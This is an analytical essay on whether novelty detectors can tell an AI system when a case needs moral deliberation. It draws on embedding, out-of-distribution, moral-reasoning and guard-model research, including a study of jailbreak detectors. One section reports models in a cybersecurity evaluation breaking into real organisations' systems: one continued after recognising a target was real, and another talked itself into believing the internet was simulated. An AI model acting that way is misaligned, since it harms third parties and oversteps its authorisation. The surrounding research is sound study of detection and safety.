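The embeddings do contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in a model that matches images with text, adding "not" changed the text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. It concludes that the model fails because of how it compares embeddings. Cao improved the comparison without retraining the models, by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the embedding model on sets of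 three contrasting sentences produced by a language model. Cao warns that fine-tuning for negation may make embeddings worse at other tasks, such as finding texts on the same topic.

A message that Mrs K. does not consent raises no new moral question, since the agency already knows how to handle a refusal. But if a word that reverses the meaning changes an embedding so little, a change in who gives consent may also change it little. Giving consent extra weight would help, but the designer would have to know in advance that consent mattered, and a novelty detector was attractive partly because it seemed to remove that requirement.

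### Features that the representation drops

Extra weight cannot restore information that the representation has lost. Write $\phi(x)$ for the representation of $x$. If two inputs satisfy

$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \quad\text{but}\quad m(x_1) \neq m(x_2),$$

every score computed from $\phi$ will be the same for both. A better formula, another threshold or a larger archive would make no difference. Suppose the agency removes the sender's details before it computes embeddings, to protect privacy. Mrs K.'s own consent and her software agent's consent could then have identical embeddings, and no detector that used them could tell which was which.

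Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, for example, learned features that barely distinguished dogs from cats. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether short film reviews were favourable, and repeatedly tested during training how well its embeddings revealed general features such as sentence length. As the model became better at judging reviews, those features became harder to read from its embeddings, and detection of reviews from another collection became worse. Length alone would have separated the two collections well, because reviews in the other collection averaged 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in the training collection averaged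 19.

That is a correlation, but the researchers also tried training methods meant to preserve the original features. With the best of these, the detector missed 60% of texts with an unfamiliar background, down from 81%. The original model missed only 30%, so much of the loss remained.

Training an assistant only to sort messages into bookings, changes and cancellations does not reward it for preserving information about who gave consent. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that image classifiers lose information in this way because they learn small weights for features that don't help separate the known classes, even though some of those features would help identify unknown ones. It also notes that existing methods detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. A cancellation from a software agent has all the usual features and one new one, so these methods would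 have little to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues improved detection on images by using the features both before and after the small weights reduce them. This can help only if the earlier features still contain the relevant information. A designer can check by training a simple classifier to predict from the embeddings whether a person or a program gave consent. If it succeeds, the feature is present and the detector may only need to give it more weight. Failure is weaker evidence that the feature is absent, because a more complex classifier might still find it.

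### Facts outside the message

Sometimes the system never receives the decisive fact. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* describes an input as $x = X(\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the underlying situation and $X$ is the process that turns it into an observation. For a photograph, $\omega$ is the object and $X$ depends on the lighting and the camera. In the paper, whether something is an anomaly depends on $\omega$, and $x$ only provides information about $\omega$. The paper's proofs concern changes of representation that lose no information, but a message to a care agency leaves out most of the situation behind it.

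A client who is going to stay with her family could write "No visits next week, please." So could the client whose frail brother relies on the meals her carer cooks, and her situation is morally unsettled because the agency's rules conflict. The two messages have the same $x$, so even a perfect model of past messages would give them the same score, and a person who saw only the text couldn't tell them apart either. Strictly, the moral description therefore belongs to the situation $\omega$, and $m(x)$ is shorthand for the description of the situation behind the message.

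The agency could add the client's record to the input. The input might then contain the decisive fact, though the rest of the record could make it harder to detect. But the brother has never been a client, so the record may not mention him. Somebody would have to ask who else eats the meals, and a detector given only the message and the record provides no particular reason to ask.

### Common cases without an answer

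Even with a complete and accurate moral description of each case, a detector that scores cases by how often similar descriptions have occurred can stop flagging a moral question before anyone has settled it. Suppose software agents start sending consent on behalf of many clients, and the agency adds every message to its reference data. A detector that uses the distance to the tenth-closest neighbour might flag the first ten messages. When the eleventh arrives, the archive contains ten close matches, so the detector no longer flags it, even though nobody has decided whether a program may consent for a client.

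The agency might keep accepting such consent only because the assistant accepted the early messages. Sinha and colleagues suggest letting the detector learn from the slow process, which is reasonable for a keyboard on a landing site once the slow process has found it harmless. For software consent, the agency should record a case as settled only after someone with the authority to decide it has done so. A single decision may be enough, as with the ambulance in the park.

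### Experiments that separate style from content

The closest experimental parallel in text comes from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora, Huang and He, which compared detectors on background shifts and semantic shifts. The researchers used 14 pairs of English text collections, treating one collection in each pair as ordinary data. One detector used the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the ordinary data. The other used the text's average per-token likelihood under GPT-2, a language model of about the same size fine-tuned on the same data. Averaging over tokens avoided penalising long texts.

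In theory, the two scores should respond to different changes. Suppose an input consists of background features $b$ and content features $c$, which are independent, and the background doesn't depend on the correct label $y$. Then

$$p(x) = p(b)\,p(c), \qquad p(y\mid x) \propto p(c\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background affects the likelihood but cancels out of the classifier's probabilities. Arora and colleagues first confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 200 features and exact formulas for both scores, so that errors in fitting a model could not explain it. Their results on real text included these AUROCs:

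| Ordinary data | Unfamiliar data | Shift | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
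| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except the one in the last row. The low score for confidence on business reviews may not be a fault, because the classifier classified those reviews as accurately as film reviews, so its high confidence was justified.

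In another test, which is closer to the moral problem, people turned favourable film reviews unfavourable, or the reverse, by editing them as little as possible. The correct answer changed while nearly everything else stayed the same. Detecting the edited reviews by likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.535, and detecting them by confidence gave 0.637. A simple classifier given examples of both original and edited reviews reached 0.775 from word counts alone, so the texts contained evidence that both detectors missed.

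Likelihood did far worse on sentence pairs whose second sentence used an antonym to contradict the first. Its AUROC was 0.045, which means it usually ranked these pairs as more typical than the ordinary ones. The second sentence repeated so much of the first that a language model could easily predict it.

Chen and colleagues later confirmed the main pattern on eight benchmarks and added detectors that measure distance. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar texts each detector missed when it accepted 95% of ordinary texts:

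| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Likelihood | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, original model | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Both distances combined | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Distance in the right representation did better than either of the earlier methods, but no single existing detector did well on both shifts. The last row is Chen and colleagues' method, which puts the two distances on a common scale and averages them. It still missed more than a third of the inputs from each shift.

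Larger language models improved the detection of new content. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. When the unfamiliar texts came from a different domain, distance scores had AUROCs of at least 0.99 at every model size. A harder test treated some kinds of banking request as ordinary and others as new. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary requests, cosine distance missed 59% of the new requests with the smallest model and 20% with the largest. Confidence scores missed 60% even with the largest model.

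Image detectors show a similar bias towards changes of style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) hand-picked 637 new image classes that closely resembled the ordinary data in style. They compared these with images of familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, matching the two groups by their distance from the ordinary images in a separate model's features. At similar distances, modern detectors responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged, but two of the detectors scored the image as much more unusual.

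### New content and new moral questions

A semantic shift depends on the categories of a task, so it is not the same as moral novelty. These categories can be unclear even for images. Yang and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class if the categories are dogs and vehicles, but an unfamiliar kind of animal if they are animals and vehicles.

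A request to witness a will is new content for the agency's assistant, but a single sentence in the staff handbook might forbid carers to witness wills. The software agent's message is an ordinary cancellation as far as the assistant's task is concerned. A perfect detector of semantic shift would therefore raise a false alarm about the will and miss the question of consent. Similarly, the edits in the film-review test reversed the right answer without raising any question about what makes a review favourable.

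The agency could instead train a classifier on moral categories, such as valid and invalid consent. When a semantic shift introduces a new class, the classifier can't label it correctly, but a person who knows the class usually can. People don't yet have an accepted label for the software agent's consent.

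## Familiar-looking requests with unfamiliar stakes

The example of the software agent's consent is invented. The evidence from real cases mostly concerns simpler misses, in which a small change to a familiar situation alters the stakes or the right answer. These cases show that a model or a person treated a changed situation as a familiar one. Nobody ran a novelty detector in any of them, so we can only infer whether one would have flagged the change.

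### Well-known dilemmas with a changed detail

In a standard medical ethics case, a child needs a blood transfusion and the parents refuse it for religious reasons. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many of the commercial language models they tested still recommended overriding the refusal, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group that helped run the study.

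The researchers also altered an old riddle. In the original, a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. The altered version states that the boy's father is the surgeon, yet some models answered that the surgeon must be his mother. Mount Sinai's summary gives no error rates, so these examples show that models make this mistake, but not how often.

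In the transfusion case the stakes are the same as in the original, and the prompt contains every fact the model needs. The moral question has disappeared, because the parents agree with the doctors. A trigger would have helped here only by making the model reread the case. The mistake could still do harm if a hospital took legal action against parents who had never refused anything.

Changing a famous case also helps show whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of telling these apart, which affects moral tests in general and which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. If a model only reproduces the answer to the original case, that answer may not fit the altered one.

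In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) measured how far ethical ratings move when a small edit changes the meaning of a scenario. They took 30 short scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words in each, or sometimes a single letter. In one scenario, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". In an online survey, 374 people in the United States rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions ten times. One of them, CENTAUR, is Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

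| Raters | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |

People gave a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners an average rating of 2.60, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64.

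The result is weaker for Llama and CENTAUR. After correction for multiple tests, their correlations in the table were not significantly different from people's. However, a second analysis found that the rewording affected each of these models differently than it affected people.

Few of the reworded scenarios are morally new. One replaced an elderly neighbour with a mosquito as the victim of a closing lift door. Accepted guidance already settles that case, and GPT-4o mini's rating of −3.28 was a mistake. The stakes rose in a few scenarios, such as one in which a person pays off debts before buying food for their children. The experiment is therefore good evidence that quick answers can follow the wording instead of the meaning, but it provides little evidence about open moral questions.

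A novelty detector might have flagged the strangest scenarios, such as a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. It would have been less likely to flag a person who gives away a coat when it is warm instead of cold. Arora, Huang and He's likelihood detector did barely better than chance on film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the verdict.

Some of the models' errors may come from how researchers phrase their questions. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), a reply to this and similar criticism, found that better prompts brought models' answers closer to people's. Researchers can use this finding because they choose the prompt, but a care agency's clients will not word their messages to suit the assistant.

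A model's answer can also change when nothing morally relevant has changed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study's trolley and footbridge questions 1,000 times each, then asked reworded versions 100 times each. The trolley result changed with the wording, while the footbridge result largely stayed the same. The original trolley prompt opened with "You know the Trolley Problem", which may have led a model to give a default answer learned in training without considering the trade-off. One of the new versions therefore described the situation without naming it.

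A good test therefore needs changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that should not. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley scenarios, many of them altered. In one, the side track holds four people instead of one, so pulling the lever saves a net one life instead of four. In another, the five potential victims are lobsters. A one-word edit can change the stakes that much without raising the whole text's distance score enough to trigger an alarm.

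### Slower reasoning and newer models

Triggering deliberation helps only if the deliberation catches the changed detail, and reasoning models sometimes miss it. Fibonacci asked how fast a population of rabbits grows when every mature pair breeds each month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changed the problem by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and returned to the familiar growth pattern.

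*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models that solve famous puzzles tend to fail versions edited to be trivial, and *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar collapse on slightly modified logic puzzles. Puzzle writers for the first paper had to check that large models still gave the old answer, and otherwise edit the puzzle or try another. Its failure rates therefore apply to puzzles selected because models failed them, and altered puzzles in general are probably easier. Puzzles also have no moral content, although the transfusion case suggests that the same habit extends to ethics.

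The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The largest moral test of 2026 models instead measured whether they ignore irrelevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) had found that several models were significantly worse than people at distinguishing the morally relevant features of a case from irrelevant detail. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion.

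Researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the request with an irrelevant addition, such as an emotional story, unimportant details or an unrelated earlier conversation, and compared the lists by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The additions often changed the number of features a model listed, but each model's average similarity stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model's average fell to about that level in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

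Stable answers are not enough, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" for every case would be perfectly stable. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some reason for this worry. It scored models' explanations on a scale of moral development, and the averages for six dilemmas lay between 5.28 and 5.61. However, two explanations at the same stage can recommend opposite actions, and the low similarity between lists for unrelated cases suggests that the eight models were not using a single template.

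The measure would work less well for testing relevant changes. Cao found that embeddings often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. If a model's list changed from "the patient consented" to "the patient did not consent", the similarity score might barely fall. A retest of the transfusion case on current models would therefore need people, or at least a more precise method, to check the statements about consent in each answer.

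### The same request from a different person

The stakes of a request can depend on who makes it. Suppose a client asks the home-care agency to have her carer bring grapefruit juice with breakfast. The juice is harmless for most people, but it can be dangerous for someone who takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol medicine, because it can raise the amount of the drug in the blood.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) presents U-SafeBench, a benchmark for cases like this. The paper defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but puts a particular group of users at risk. To pass, a model must recognise the risk to that group and refuse.

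A detector that scores only the request cannot beat chance on a test of this kind if every request appears once with a user at risk and once with a user who is not. Let there be $n$ requests with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Both groups then have the same scores, and

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

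Whenever one request outscores another, the same two requests also occur with the users swapped, which cancels the advantage.

Novelty would still be a poor guide to danger if the agency also gave its detector the client's record. Suppose one message in 100 asks for grapefruit juice and one client in 20 takes simvastatin, independently of each other. The combination occurs once in 2,000 messages, a Shannon surprise of about 11 bits. If one message in 100 asks for marmalade and one client in 20 keeps a parrot, also independently, a parrot owner's request for marmalade has the same surprise. The input includes both facts about the first client, but her request is more dangerous because grapefruit juice interacts with simvastatin, and the agency's archive of messages may not contain that information.

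The grapefruit case has unusual stakes but raises no new moral question, since everyone agrees that the carer should not bring the juice. The same is true of many choices in *ManagerBench* (2025), a benchmark of business decisions in which a model must choose between a harmful action that achieves its goal and a safe one that performs worse. *ManagerBench* varies the type of harm and the size of the stakes, and people checked that the examples were realistic and the harm genuine. A parallel set offers similar choices in which the harmful option damages only objects.

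The second set exposes models that avoid all damage, however trivial. Tests of a trigger need the same comparison. A trigger that fired as often for a scratched table as for an injured worker would be responding to the topic of damage rather than its severity, and would waste much of the deliberation on minor cases.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

An agent may also mistake a real situation for a practice one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was being tested on whether it could break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and it was given no limits on where it could look. The environment did have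 internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system.

At first, it was reasonable for the models to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. The prompt described it that way, and such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a mistake. The starting input omitted the decisive fact that the targets were real, so a detector that used past exercises as its reference data might have classed them as ordinary.

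Signs that the targets were real appeared later, and the models responded to them differently. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs, and those four all affected the same company and yielded several hundred rows of its data. In each, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later attributed the model's decision to continue to this assumption in all the runs where it knew the system was real, although Anthropic's account of the four runs mentions the assumption in only two.

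Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that releasing harmful software would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the organisations that had certified the security of its connections and because the systems showed dates in 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems. A novelty detector might well have flagged both clues as unfamiliar, but the model had already noticed them and taken them as proof that its surroundings were fake.

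The third model, an internal research version, realised late in its run that a system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models. It also regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it has an obvious interest in that judgement. It was discussing an outside review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

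The stakes in these runs were new because real organisations could suffer harm, but the moral question was familiar. Accepted guidance already forbids breaking into a stranger's computers, and Mythos 5 had reached the same verdict about its own plan, so the models needed to settle a question of fact.

A simple calculation shows why a small doubt about that fact can matter. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $H$ the harm of an attack on a real target, and $C$ the cost of stopping to ask. Asking is worthwhile if

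$$pH > C.$$

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which can serve as a rough starting value for $p$. Suppose the model then sees a sign that is 20 times as likely with a real target as with a simulated one. The probability rises only to about one in 1,200, so the model would be right to think it was almost certainly in a simulation. But asking would still be worthwhile if a break-in would do more than about 1,200 times as much harm as asking, and a break-in could easily harm a company that much more than a pause in one test run.

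Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. That incident fits this pattern less well because OpenAI's models had first broken out of an isolated test environment, whereas the connection was already open in Anthropic's tests.

### Pinto fires and the space shuttle

People can treat serious cases as routine too. In the early 1970s, Dennis Gioia was coordinating vehicle recalls at Ford when the company began receiving reports of its small car, the Pinto, catching fire after low-speed rear-end collisions. He later became a management scholar and examined his own role in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992).

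Gioia explains his vote against recalling the Ford Pinto by what psychologists call a script, a learned routine for handling a familiar type of situation. His office received far more reports than anyone could study closely, so he looked for faults that occurred often or had a clear cause. The Pinto reports were few, and they did not show that any particular part kept breaking. Gioia recalls that the burned wreck of a Pinto disturbed him enough to raise the matter, but after discussing it, everyone in the group voted against a recall. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, after Gioia had left the company. He came to believe that Ford had been obliged to recall them earlier, but he does not remember feeling strongly, when he voted, that the issue was a moral one.

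The reports showed the danger to life, so the relevant facts were not missing. It is harder to say whether the moral question was new. Under accepted guidance, a manufacturer should repair a defect that kills people, but it was less clear how much risk was acceptable in a cheap car that met the legal standards of its day. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that the Pinto's overall safety record was similar to that of other small cars. Gioia wrote almost two decades after the events, and after the public outcry, so hindsight may have shaped his account.

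Ford's routine responded to frequency, so it was almost the reverse of a novelty detector. A detector would have been most likely to flag the first report of a burning Pinto, and less likely to flag each later one. Ford's routine did not respond to the first few reports, and would have responded only if there had been many more. Neither rule depends on how badly the people in the car were hurt.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more gradual process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that hot gas was not supposed to damage. When engineers found damage after a flight, they investigated, judged that there was still enough safety margin, and accepted it. The next instance seemed less alarming because they had already accepted something similar. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved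 were mostly following the rules. In January 1986 a seal failed on the shuttle Challenger, and all seven astronauts died.

The air at that launch was about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any previous one, so even a crude novelty detector for temperature would have raised an alarm. Engineers at the company that made the boosters also argued against launching the night before, because they feared that cold would stiffen the seals, but managers overruled them. The stakes were very high, and slow deliberation did take place. The dispute was about evidence rather than an open moral question, since everyone knew it would be wrong to launch a shuttle that would probably explode.

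### Retraining on open questions

Retraining could reproduce both patterns in an AI system. In the earlier example of software consent, ten similar messages were enough to stop a distance score from triggering deliberation. Repetition can have the same effect on a score based on the fast process's confidence.

Suppose the agency retrains its assistant on the assistant's own past decisions, and that after accepting software consent $n$ times the assistant gives acceptance a probability of

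$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, a simple model of learning from repeated outcomes. The probability starts at 50% and rises to 92% after ten acceptances and 99% after 98, while the uncertainty score falls from 0.50 to 0.01. Both triggers then classify the question as routine, although nobody at the agency has settled it and the assistant's confidence comes only from its own earlier answers.

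Gradual change can have the same effect without any exact repetition. Suppose no client in the archive has gone more than two days without a visit, and the detector flags a request only if it would leave a gap more than one day longer than the closest one in the archive. A request for a three-day gap raises no alarm. If the agency adds it to the reference data, a four-day gap will raise none either. After $k$ such updates, the longest gap that passes unflagged is

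$$g_k = 3 + k$$

days, so four updates are enough to let a client spend a week alone. With the original reference data, a detector would have flagged the four-day request.

The agency could compromise by adding ordinary messages to its reference data and leaving out unsettled cases. This is better than never updating the data, which would cause more and more false alarms as medicines, services and ways of writing changed. As an unsettled case, software consent would keep raising an alarm, perhaps every day. To avoid deliberating from scratch each time, the assistant could attach each new message to a single open question awaiting a manager's decision, and telephone the client in the meantime.

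That precaution would not have caught the damage to the shuttle's seals, because people with the authority to decide had accepted the damage flight after flight. A record of decisions also needs to include the reasons for each decision and the conditions it covered. If the agency let a client go three days without a visit because her daughter was staying with her, that decision doesn't justify leaving another client alone for three days, much less a week.

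## What happens when unusual text is treated as a warning sign

Researchers have used novelty detectors to screen requests to language models. Most filters for this purpose, called guard models, learn from examples of harmful text. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Trust The Typical*. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts and flags whatever differs from them.

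Like the designers of the delivery drone, they want a detector that doesn't depend on a list of known dangers. They also argue that a prompt has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for an attack that ends in a string of random-looking characters, but much less so for a plain question about how to poison a neighbour's dog.

### How T3 scores a prompt

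T3's reference data are about 40,000 prompts from public collections of questions and instructions for AI assistants, such as Alpaca and Dolly. T3 uses three models to compute separate embeddings of each prompt, then scales each embedding to length 1. A difference between prompts that is barely visible in one model's embeddings may be clearer in another's.

For each embedding model, T3 computes four statistics. The first two use a ball around each reference prompt that just reaches that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. *Precision* records whether the new prompt lies inside any of these balls, and *density* measures how many it lies inside. The other two use a ball around the new prompt that just reaches that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. *Recall* is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and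 *coverage* records whether it contains any.

This gives twelve numbers for each prompt. In the version discussed here, a one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the combinations of numbers typical of safe prompts, and T3 scores new prompts by where they fall relative to that boundary. Another version fits a Gaussian mixture to the same numbers.

Recall and coverage depend on what else is in the batch. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the batch is as large as the reference set. If both come from the same distribution, each near neighbour of a new prompt is equally likely to come from either. The ball contains no reference prompt only if the five nearest neighbours all come from the batch, which happens with probability $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. If prompts of that kind are nine times as common in the batch as in the reference data, the probability is $(9/10)^5$, or about 59%.

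T3 can therefore detect a large group of similar new messages very well. But a single odd message in an otherwise ordinary batch would still have only the 3% chance, however odd it was, because its nearest neighbours would be ordinary messages from both sets. Only precision and density could then detect it. When Ganguly and colleagues used just those two statistics on four collections of harmful text, the error rate (FPR@95) was between 21% and 35%, compared with below 2% when they used all four statistics. A home-care agency that receives one odd message a week should expect an error rate closer to the 21% to 35% range.

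### Toxic text and harmful instructions

The table gives T3's AUROC for separating harmful text from safe prompts that it had not seen before, and the AUROC of an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the same collections:

| Harmful text | T3 (one-class SVM) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or hateful text (six collections) | 0.96–0.99 | 0.62–0.73 |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.54 |
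| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.23 |

T3 did far better than the simpler score, but its results varied widely. It was nearly perfect on some collections of hateful text and little better than chance on BeaverTails and XSTest, where people mostly ask for harmful things in plain language. On five of the six collections of harmful requests, the harmful requests usually scored as more typical than the safe ones by Mahalanobis distance, probably because many are short, grammatical instructions much like those in the reference data.

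The XSTest result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain which questions T3 was supposed to flag. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound alarming and similar questions that really are harmful. An AUROC near 0.5 would be good if the questions were harmless. The reported error rates are all multiples of 1/210, which suggests 210 questions, although XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe ones. Guard models reached up to 0.84 on the same test, so most of the questions were probably harmful, and T3 missed a difference that other models could detect.

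T3 can check a language model's answer every 20 tokens while the model is still writing, and this slows generation only slightly. Generation time increased by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

### Harm or genre

In most of these tests, the harmful text comes from one set of collections and the safe text from another. A hateful tweet differs from a polite request to an assistant in length, slang and purpose as well as in hatred, so T3 could separate the two without detecting the hatred. A test would have to include harmless tweets to rule this out.

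The same problem affects T3's results in specialised fields. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.998 on prompts that break human resources rules, but the safe prompts came from the general mixture, so a detector that flagged every question about human resources might have done just as well. Topic alone can be enough for a detector to tell two sets of text apart. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the ordinary data and texts on subjects such as philosophy and cooking as the unfamiliar data, nearly every method they tried worked extremely well.

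T3's AUROC was also stable across languages, staying between 0.977 and 0.982 on a benchmark of toxic prompts in 14 languages. The researchers conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric signature in every language. But the safe prompts again came from a different collection, so the signature could be a feature of the benchmark's prompts rather than of harmful content. The test doesn't show whether T3 would accept a harmless Turkish request written in the same style as the toxic ones.

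Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on 46 prompts that disguise a harmful request as a student's question, such as "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". T3 detected them with an AUROC of 0.98, and the researchers take this as evidence that resembling a safe question is not enough to evade detection. However, the safe prompts were ordinary ones from Dolly. A fairer comparison would have included harmless questions from students, such as why bread rises.

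Two tests avoid this problem by taking both kinds of text from a single source. The first used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound alarming enough for some models to refuse them, together with 600 toxic ones. T3 had an AUROC of 0.93, but for this test it had been trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts. The result therefore shows how well T3 works after seeing many harmless prompts of the same kind, not how the general detector would treat them.

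The paper also reports an FPR@95 of 25% on OR-Bench, and defines this measure as the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones. But it seems to have calculated the share of harmful prompts missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of the safe ones. The test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, and almost all the error rates in the comparison are whole multiples of 1/600. Similarly, the error rate for the 46 disguised requests was 4.35%, or two in 46. If so, T3 missed 151 of the 600 harmful prompts, which means it caught about 75% of them with 5% false alarms.

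The second test used pairs of answers from an AI assistant. The answer people preferred in each pair served as safe text, and the one they rejected served as harmful text. No method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity in many of the preferred answers. But the paper's appendix lists the same collection as a quarter of the reference data for the toxicity tests, where T3 did very well, so profanity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two answers in a pair sometimes differed by a single word, and a rejected answer may be unhelpful without being harmful.

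An experiment on a different detector included unfamiliar but harmless inputs, a control that most of T3's tests lack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trained an autoencoder on harmless questions about images. The autoencoder separated these questions well from malicious inputs, but its AUROC fell by more than 20 percentage points when the researchers added two unfamiliar harmless collections, one of questions about medical images and one of instructions without images. Higher novelty scores mark an input as more suspicious, and the medical questions averaged 0.166, slightly above the malicious inputs at 0.158 and well above the familiar harmless questions at 0.099.

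### Phrasing and trigger words

Detectors trained on harmful examples can make a similar mistake. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training collections, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar collections, which suggested that the probes might not be responding to meaning.

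To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified between 83% and 100% of them correctly. The probes had largely learned the phrasing of the instructions in the malicious collections.

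The probes had also learned to react to trigger words. They raised false alarms on between 40% and 80% of harmless XSTest questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

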